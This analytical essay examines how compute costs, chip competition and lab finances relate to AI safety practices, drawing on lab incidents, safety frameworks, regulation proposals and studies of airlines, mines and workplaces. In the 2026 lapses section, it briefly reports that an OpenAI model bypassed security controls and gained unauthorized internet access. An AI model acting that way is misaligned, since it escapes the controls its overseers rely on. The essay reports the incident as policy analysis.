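Google once kept nearly all its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them, and Broadcom later disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of complete TPU systems. According to Dylan Patel, TPUs now do almost all of Anthropic's pretraining, the longest phase of training a model. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips on a large scale, and OpenAI has an agreement with AMD.

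In November 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia machines merely because it could threaten to use TPUs. This is the best-known evidence that this competition lowered a lab's costs. The estimate is plausible because Nvidia was planning a large investment in OpenAI that autumn. But the plan later shrank, and Nvidia says it charges every customer the same prices.

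Posted prices give mixed evidence on whether rival chips lower Nvidia rents. Amazon cut its rates for several types of Nvidia machine by up to 45% in June 2025, and the composite H100 index fell from $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July. Competition from Amazon's own Trainium chips could explain the cut, but cheaper H100s at smaller cloud companies could explain it equally well. During 2026, alternatives to Nvidia's chips grew quickly, but Nvidia rents still rose because the shortage affected everyone. Rival designs need many of the same memory chips and TSMC production lines as Nvidia's, so they can't relieve a shortage of either.

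AMD's prices rose along with Nvidia's. In late November, its MI300X rented for $2.78 an hour on Silicon Data's index, 10% less than an H100, even though it has more than twice the memory. Software probably accounts for the discount. Dylan Patel argues that Nvidia's real protection is that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers design their open models for its chips. He says DeepSeek's models run badly on TPUs, while Anthropic's run well on them. A lab that designs its own models can therefore make a more credible threat to leave Nvidia than a company that runs other developers' models.

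Nobody outside the labs can see whether threatening to switch chip suppliers works, because discounts on large contracts are private. The strongest sign that the threat has value is that labs keep paying to maintain software for several kinds of chip.

### DeepSeek and scarce compute

Compute became more expensive for Chinese developers. The United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, but the US government banned its sale to China too in October 2023.

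DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. Its technical report gives the cost of the final training run:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price, because DeepSeek used its own machines. The company said the total left out earlier research and experiments. It later reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1, its first widely used reasoning model, cost another $294,000. The business as a whole cost far more. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

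Some of DeepSeek's savings responded directly to the export controls. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for moving data, to make up for the chip's slow links. Other methods would have been useful even without the controls. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it stores a compressed record of earlier text to save memory. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly as cheap as the usual yearly fall in costs would predict. He favors export controls and competes with DeepSeek, but American labs were also making models much cheaper without any shortage.

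A compute shortage seems to have slowed DeepSeek's releases. After releasing R1 in January 2025, it spent the rest of the year mostly updating its existing models. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that R1's successor was late because DeepSeek had tried and failed to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek was also short of servers for its customers, so in February 2025 it stopped selling new credit for its service.

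DeepSeek's case helps separate the effects of a chip shortage from those of a cash shortage. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the chip bans. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, so it could publish its model weights and let anyone run them for free. Companies with more machines could then serve the users DeepSeek couldn't, which may have been one reason it published them. But Liang spoke more of attracting talented researchers, and Meta released its models' weights while it had plenty of chips. American labs faced more competition from cheap models as a result, which put more pressure on their prices.

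It is unclear how expensive compute became in China. The *Financial Times* found in September 2024 that small Chinese cloud companies were charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, compared with $10 in the United States. The newest chips were scarcer. In November 2026, an analyst at the publisher of a new rental price index still described actual rental prices in China as opaque, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*.

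### Competition inquiries into Nvidia

Competition authorities in several countries have examined Nvidia, but by the end of 2025 none had ordered it to change its prices or contracts.

| Authority | What it did | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | Began asking Nvidia and other companies for information in 2024 | No case filed |
| French competition authority | Searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023 and warned in 2024 of dependence on its software | No charges announced |
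| European Commission | Reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares out work among chips | Approved in December 2024 without conditions |
| China's market regulator | Opened an investigation in December 2024 into Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox | Preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025, investigation continuing |

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American officials were concerned that Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalized buyers who also used other chips. If that were true, banning these practices could help labs bargain, but it would do little to lower prices during a shortage because it wouldn't increase the supply of chips. The Chinese case has more to do with trade. China approved the Mellanox purchase on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, and American export controls later prevented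 Nvidia from selling them many of its products.

Nvidia has also gained technology without buying a company. In December 2025 it licensed the designs of Groq, an inference chip startup, and hired Groq's founder and much of its staff. Groq continued as a separate company, but labs lost a potential independent supplier of cheap inference.

Nvidia encourages competition among its customers. Dylan Patel believes that Jensen Huang directs chips to small cloud companies and money to less established labs because Nvidia would be in trouble if Google, Amazon and Microsoft owned all the data centers. Labs can then rent from more cloud providers, but they still pay Nvidia's margin whichever of these small companies they choose. They also have to compete for chips with the new labs that Nvidia funds.

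## The release record: whether money pressure shows in safety work

If a shortage of money makes labs less careful about safety, some of their known lapses should have happened when money was short. Since 2023, journalists and former employees have described several occasions when a lab shortened its tests, published safety results late or broke a promise to its safety researchers. The people involved mostly blamed these lapses on competition.

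### Days instead of months

OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its best model, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* reported in July that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a week, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. *The Wall Street Journal* later put the testing time at nine days and reported that executives wanted to upstage Google. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

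In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and one tester said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said automation had made its tests more efficient.

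OpenAI's answer may be partly right, since automated tests finish sooner on more machines. But one tester of GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

A need for cash doesn't explain either case well. OpenAI was losing money in both years, but it had Microsoft's backing in 2024, and it announced a funding round of up to $40 billion eleven days before the *Financial Times* article. It still had to show investors that it was growing, so money could have mattered indirectly.

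Google needed money much less, since it designs its own chips and its parent company earned about $100 billion in 2024. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published the model card, a report that includes safety test results, about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. During those weeks, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without such a report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

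The public was using Gemini before outsiders could check Google's test results. A late report is less serious than a skipped test, and Google may have tested the model as carefully as it said. Google has large profits and cheap chips, so rivalry is a more likely cause of the delay than compute costs.

### Compute for safety teams

Lack of compute has harmed safety work more directly inside OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team broke up in May 2024 when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly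 refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20%. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk, because the promise covered only compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a lab's compute triples every year, 20% of the original amount is about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two.

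Safety researchers compete for accelerators with the teams that serve customers and the teams that build the next model. If a safety team wanted 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 720,000 accelerator-hours, the rent would be $3.1 million at $4.29 an hour. If the lab couldn't rent more, it would have to take them from other work. Anthropic earned about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that rate, taking the accelerators from paying customers would cost the lab $21 million in sales.

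A 30% fall in chip rents would reduce the team's bill by about $900,000. But if chips remained scarce, the lab would still lose $21 million in sales by giving machines to the team instead of customers. If chips also became plentiful, the lab could rent another 1,000 for $2.2 million and take none from its customers. A lower margin at Nvidia therefore helps safety teams much more if the supply of chips also grows.

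The sales figure is an average, and a lab would presumably take machines from its least valuable uses first. It could also take them from research on stronger models. That wouldn't reduce revenue immediately, but managers who fear falling behind a rival may be even less willing to do it.

Cheaper compute could lead to more safety research even if release dates stayed the same, but not if the lab gave all the extra compute to other teams. Leike's complaint about products suggests that priorities mattered at OpenAI as well as scarcity, and outsiders cannot tell how much of any extra compute a safety team would have received.

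### Lapses and delays in 2026

The clearest retreat from a safety promise in 2026 came from Anthropic. In February it dropped its 2023 promise not to train a more powerful model unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead." Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, so it did not lack cash.

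*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. Around the same time, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on pricing and early safety policy at OpenAI, resigned over the advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig accepted in *The New York Times* that AI is expensive to run and that advertising could help pay for it, but feared that the income would tempt OpenAI to break its own rules on how to treat users. OpenAI has said that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. A chip supplier's margin has its most plausible role in this case, because higher compute prices make free users more expensive to serve. But Hitzig was warning about what OpenAI might do later, and did not report a canceled or shortened test.

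NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Dropping a protocol doesn't necessarily save money, so the finding can't establish why they did so.

Labs also delayed models in 2026, sometimes at the US government's request. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. The public release followed on July 9. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of concern about their hacking abilities. Without these requests, pressure to earn revenue might have led the labs to release the models to everyone sooner, which release dates alone would not show.

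*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them bypassed security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI delayed despite its heavy losses, though it had enough money in reserve to wait. A delay before anything had gone wrong would be a harder test, because managers would have less to justify the lost time.

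### Cheap compute and safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes a safety index twice a year. Independent experts grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The December 2025 grades allow a comparison with what each lab paid for compute and how much its business earned that year:

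| Lab | Compute in 2025 | Finances in 2025 | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rented Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium | Lost money | C+ |
| OpenAI | Rented mostly Nvidia chips | Operating loss of $20.9 billion | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Used its parent's TPUs | Parent earned over $100 billion | C |
| xAI | Owned Nvidia machines | Lost money | D |
| Meta | Owned Nvidia machines | Earned over $50 billion | D |

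The two labs that rented their compute and lost money on it received the highest grades. If expensive compute and losses led to poor safety work, Google and Meta should have done best. Anthropic came first again in the summer 2026 edition, in which seven experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of the six areas, although the panel criticized its "questionable military engagements." AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the institute faulted the whole industry for failing to address threats to human existence.

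Five companies are too few to prove much. If the rankings were random, the two renters would take the top two places one time in ten. The labs also differ in many ways besides money. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more attention to safety, which could explain Anthropic's grade regardless of what it pays for chips. The index also rewards companies for publishing their policies, so a lab that tests carefully but discloses little may get a worse grade than it deserves.

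Comparing the same lab at different times would remove some of these differences. The best evidence for money pressure would come from a lab that tested less as its cash ran out and more after it raised money, with no change in its competitors' releases. No documented case fits. Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly always been able to raise more money before running short, so there have been few times when the effect could have appeared. The record also depends on leaks, and OpenAI may appear in it so often because more of its employees talk to reporters.

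### Clauses about competitors

Labs publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards each ability requires. Several frameworks allow a lab to do less if its competitors do less.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

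Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model mainly when it believes it leads the race. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

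The reasoning has some merit, because one lab's restraint prevents less harm if a dangerous system is already available to everyone. But each lab decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, usually with incomplete information, and it gains sales if it decides they are not. Two labs could each relax their safeguards in response to the other.

None of the three companies gave itself permission to relax safeguards because it was short of money. Chip prices could still affect how often a company may relax them in response to a rival's release, by changing the number of competitors. Suppose each rival independently has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a high-risk system without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 27% with three rivals and 47% with six. If cheaper compute brought three more labs to the frontier, careful labs would have an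 excuse to relax their safeguards much more often.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts on its developers' intentions). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

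Anthropic has delayed its next model to January and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and some launches have already slipped. It had previously moved dozens of technical staff from building stronger models to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others.

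Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic could probably bear the lost sales. If the next model would have raised revenue by 20%, and the delay pushed its release back by the full six weeks, Anthropic would lose about $1.6 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue, or about 1% of the cash it held in September. It would lose more if customers left for a better model in the meantime and didn't return.

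Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price can't show why investors bought. They may have thought that customers value caution or that the laws Amodei proposed would hold back competitors, or they may have reacted to something else.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post about the essay, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing Anthropic's original schedule, but the transfer of staff and the halt to general releases are harder to explain as part of a normal development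 cycle.

In a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, postponing the run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also leaves out the delay's other purpose, which is to protect the model's weights. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft, the benefit could be large even if AI progress barely slows.

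Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days from every frontier lab. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human. Their results appear in the last column below, next to Lifland's:

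| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The waits add up because each new model brings another one. They slow research by less than their total length, since a lab can keep working with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The two analyses also use the same quantitative model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

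Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is so short that the promise is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. Lifland views waiting periods more favorably but would also prefer a pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

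A waiting period costs a lab much less revenue than a delayed release. During those 14 days Anthropic may not use the new model to improve its successors, but the promise doesn't stop it from selling the model. A lab short of cash could accept such a rule more easily than one that feared losing the race. The halt to general releases does postpone sales, so it is stronger evidence that Anthropic can resist pressure to make money. But Anthropic made these decisions with more than $100 billion in the bank, so they don't show what it would do without that money.

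### The case for rules that bind every lab

Amodei argues that competition limits what one careful company can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he admits that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom." Anthropic's strategy has been to set an example that others copy. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies often then become interested in it. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he concedes that this strategy works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field.

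His proposed law would have five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A waiting period would limit the use of new models to build their successors.
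5. The government could block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

Many people inside the labs agree that no company can easily slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" against doing so and asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. In Gan's model of the race, a lab that slows down alone reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

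The heads of competing labs have also supported a slower pace. The four biggest labs endorsed one within nine hours in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By early December, however, Congress had passed no law and the companies had only the voluntary White House accord (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), and a lab gives up little by publicly supporting a slower pace while no rule requires it.

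A rule that applied to every lab would remove the fear of losing customers to a lab that hurried, but labs would still have to pay their suppliers. For example, if a law delayed every lab's next model by three months, each would still owe for that quarter, and the one with the least cash would suffer most.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a company shapes regulation to protect itself from competition. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that small developers can't. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but a quarter of the revenue of a startup that earns $200 million.

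Other critics point to Anthropic's finances. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep more competitors out of the market unless its revenue keeps growing very fast. On this view, large compute bills push a lab to seek regulation as well as to rush. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are dangerous but objects to letting the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares decide how fast everyone should go.

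A motive to block competitors doesn't make a rule bad, and Anthropic would have reason to support these rules whether it cared about safety, profit or both. Whom the law covers matters more. Amodei proposes it for frontier companies, and a company entering the frontier has to pay far more for compute than for audits. For example, $50 million of compliance would add about 3% to the cost of a $1.5 billion frontier training run. Sacks worries about the many small custom models that businesses use, and his objection would be much stronger if the law covered those too. Safety advocates answer that small models can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

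Delays could hurt a newcomer more than fees would. A startup that pays $1 billion a year for compute and has no other product would owe its suppliers about $205 million over a 75-day wait for permission to release its first model. An established lab could keep selling its old model during the wait. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by starting its tests during training, but the startup would still need more cash than it would without the rule.

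Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers to discipline AI companies through product liability. Companies would pay for the harm they caused and could decide how much to test. This would spare small developers the fixed costs of an approval system. But liability would restrain a lab least when it was close to bankruptcy, because it would have little left to lose.

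## Studies of other industries: finances, competition and safety

US airlines, mines and factories must report their accidents, so economists can compare companies' safety records with their finances. AI labs have no comparable public record. In those other industries, some economists have measured how safety changes when companies run short of money, and others have measured how it changes when companies face more competitors. Cheaper compute could bring a lab both more money and more competitors.

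### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accidents of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins the year before. Using the earlier year's margin matters because an accident is expensive and would lower that year's margin. Rose also allowed for differences in routes and experience, and for improvement in safety over time. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

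Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years, to check whether good managers were better at both making money and preventing accidents. The effect of profits on accidents became larger, so airlines tended to have more accidents after years when they were less profitable than usual.

The effect depended on the size of the airline. Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious injury or damage, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin went with these changes:

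| Size of airline | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0 to 2.8% fewer | 4 to 8% fewer |
| Medium | 0.4 to 1.8% fewer | 2 to 3% fewer |
| Large | No clear effect | 0.7 to 1.4% more |

Rose suggests that the largest airlines may be able to raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airline safety, may watch them more closely. Anthropic and OpenAI can also raise money easily, so in that respect the large airlines are the better comparison.

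The study's main weakness is that accidents are rare. The sample contained nearly 1,000, which was barely enough to distinguish the main result from chance and too few to confirm that the effect on accidents differed by size.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) mentions two later airline studies. Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. Mishandled bags and delays are much more common than accidents and so easier to measure, but they are a poor guide to safety because passengers notice a lost bag at once and may never learn about skipped maintenance. Dionne and colleagues (1997) found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. This fits the earlier example of a lab close to bankruptcy, whose owners have little left to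 lose.

### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw's own study covers many more companies. They matched injury reports from 25,380 US workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. More injuries didn't predict higher debt later, so injury costs probably didn't drive companies into debt. But a company's cash holdings made no difference once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself in other years.

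Debt could still go along with something else that causes injuries, such as heavy machinery, which is dangerous and also easy to borrow against. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared workplaces whose owners were affected with similar ones whose owners were not:

| Event | Affected workplaces | Effect on injuries | Main weakness |
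|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Owner had foreign profits | 8.7% fewer | Companies with foreign profits may differ in unseen ways |
| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Owner had a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the freeze |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Owner also produced oil | 8.4% fewer when prices rose | Only 19 affected companies |

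These percentages are for a change in cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets, far larger than most companies experienced. The tax windfall averaged about 4% of assets and reduced injuries by about 2.4%. None of the three results would be convincing alone, but together they are fairly strong evidence because the events affected different companies and a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern each time.

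By contrast, an earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries rise after a company breaks loan conditions, which gives its creditors the power to demand cost cuts. Anthropic's lease with Broadcom gives a supplier similar power if Anthropic defaults. A lab that rents compute without borrowing might face less of this pressure, even if it paid the same price for chips.

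### Pressure at profitable companies

A profitable company can still economize on safety. In 2005, when BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw recount that investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

Financial targets can create such pressure. Stock market analysts forecast each company's earnings, and a narrow miss can be expensive. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a post by Caskey and Ozel on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent per share. The post summarizes their study of injuries at companies that met or only just beat their forecasts, which are the companies most likely to have made extra efforts to meet them.

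According to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that just met earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, a difference of about 12%. The difference was between 5 and 15% after the researchers allowed for other factors. The sample covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly workplace reports, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Injuries rose most where companies had cut optional spending or got more output from each worker. The study can't show which companies made a special effort to meet a forecast, since some would have landed close to it anyway.

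Airlines similarly had more accidents when their profits were close to their targets. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for a target. The result complicates Rose's finding, which would suggest that airlines with very poor results were the most dangerous. Perhaps an airline far below its goal gives up on reaching it that year, while one just short of it can still reach it by spending a little less on maintenance.

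Labs may behave the same way when they are just short of a target like those in Google's contract with Anthropic. As a listed company, Anthropic now also has analysts' forecasts to meet. Cheaper chips would help it meet the next forecast, but analysts would soon raise their estimates to reflect the lower costs.

Analysts can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, especially where unions and internal controls are weak. Managers at these companies were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between forecasts and injuries in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Governments also buy AI, so they could make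 a lab's contracts depend on its safety record.

### Higher prices and busier mines

Money can also tempt a company to produce more, which may be dangerous in itself. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated this temptation from the benefit of having more cash. In their model, a mine chooses its output *q* and its safety equipment *E* to maximize:

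*p* × *q* − κ × *A*(*q*, *T*, *E*) − *R* × *E*

Here *p* is the price of the metal, *A* is the number of accidents, κ is what each accident costs the mine, *T* is safety training and *R* is the cost of obtaining equipment. When the price rises, the mine digs faster and spends less time on training, so accidents increase. But the higher price also improves the mine's finances, so it can borrow more cheaply and buy more equipment, which reduces accidents. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

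Charles and colleagues tested the model on US metal mines, using three decades of world prices for 16 metals. A single mine has little influence on those prices, so price changes serve well as outside shocks. A 1% price rise led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13% more violations of safety rules, so the incentive to produce more outweighed the safety benefit of better finances.

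Charles and colleagues then looked at mines whose owner also mined another metal. When the other metal's price rose, the owner had more cash but no new reason to hurry production at the first mine, and injuries there fell. They conclude that a shortage of money does harm safety, but that a boom can do more harm.

Demand for Anthropic's models has grown so fast that its situation resembles a mine's when the price of its own metal rises. A cut in the hourly price of compute would give the lab more cash and also make every extra customer or training run more profitable. A refund on last year's compute rent would be closer to cash from a sister mine, because it would add money without making extra work more profitable. The comparison is loose because digging faster is physically dangerous, whereas an AI lab can serve twice as many customers with the same model without necessarily doubling the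 risk.

### Competition for customers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. The state sets the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010.

Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so the extra competitor led to a pass for one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times this effect, and the effect faded out at around the sixth.

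Bennett and colleagues still found the effect after allowing for each car's model, age and mileage, in case denser neighborhoods simply had cleaner cars. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had neighbors. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate, and almost vanished for newer cars. A test that is hard to cheat on may therefore protect safety even in a competitive market.

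New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. But they were stricter to begin with. The estimates imply that they became more lenient than established garages only when they had at least five close neighbors, and the average garage had fewer than two.

The study's main weakness as a comparison for AI labs is that these customers wanted the garage to break the rules. Most of a lab's customers don't want an unsafe model, though some want one that refuses fewer requests. The study is more relevant to the companies that test AI models. If labs could choose and pay the licensed testers in Amodei's proposed law, those testers would have the same reason to be lenient as the garages did. A regulator could avoid this by assigning testers to labs.

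### Competition to be first

Scientists race for credit even when no customers are involved. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database scores the quality of each structure on objective measures, which is rare in science.

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who keeps working on a project improves it but risks losing the credit to someone who publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them the most. As the model predicts, scientists in the data finished the protein structures with the most potential sooner and at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the poor structures deposited since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

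Important proteins might also be harder to work on, which would lower quality even if scientists weren't racing to publish. But difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

This study is the closest of these to the research side of an AI lab, and it suggests that rivalry can make researchers rush even when they aren't short of money. The damage is easier to repair in biology, though, because another team can improve a poor structure later. A lab can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded its weights.

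### Evidence that competition helps

Competition can also discourage carelessness. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarizes a study in which companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Companies that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but only if they had strong competitors that customers could switch to. Misconduct drives customers away only if they find out about it and care. The companies in the study also differed in many ways besides how much competition they faced.

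Airlines are a useful test of how competition affects safety because the US government stopped controlling their fares and routes in 1978. Nine of the airlines in Rose's sample began scheduled interstate flights after that. Rose found no increase in accident risk, even though lower profits were associated with more accidents. The FAA continued to regulate safety, so the result doesn't show what competition would have done without that regulation.

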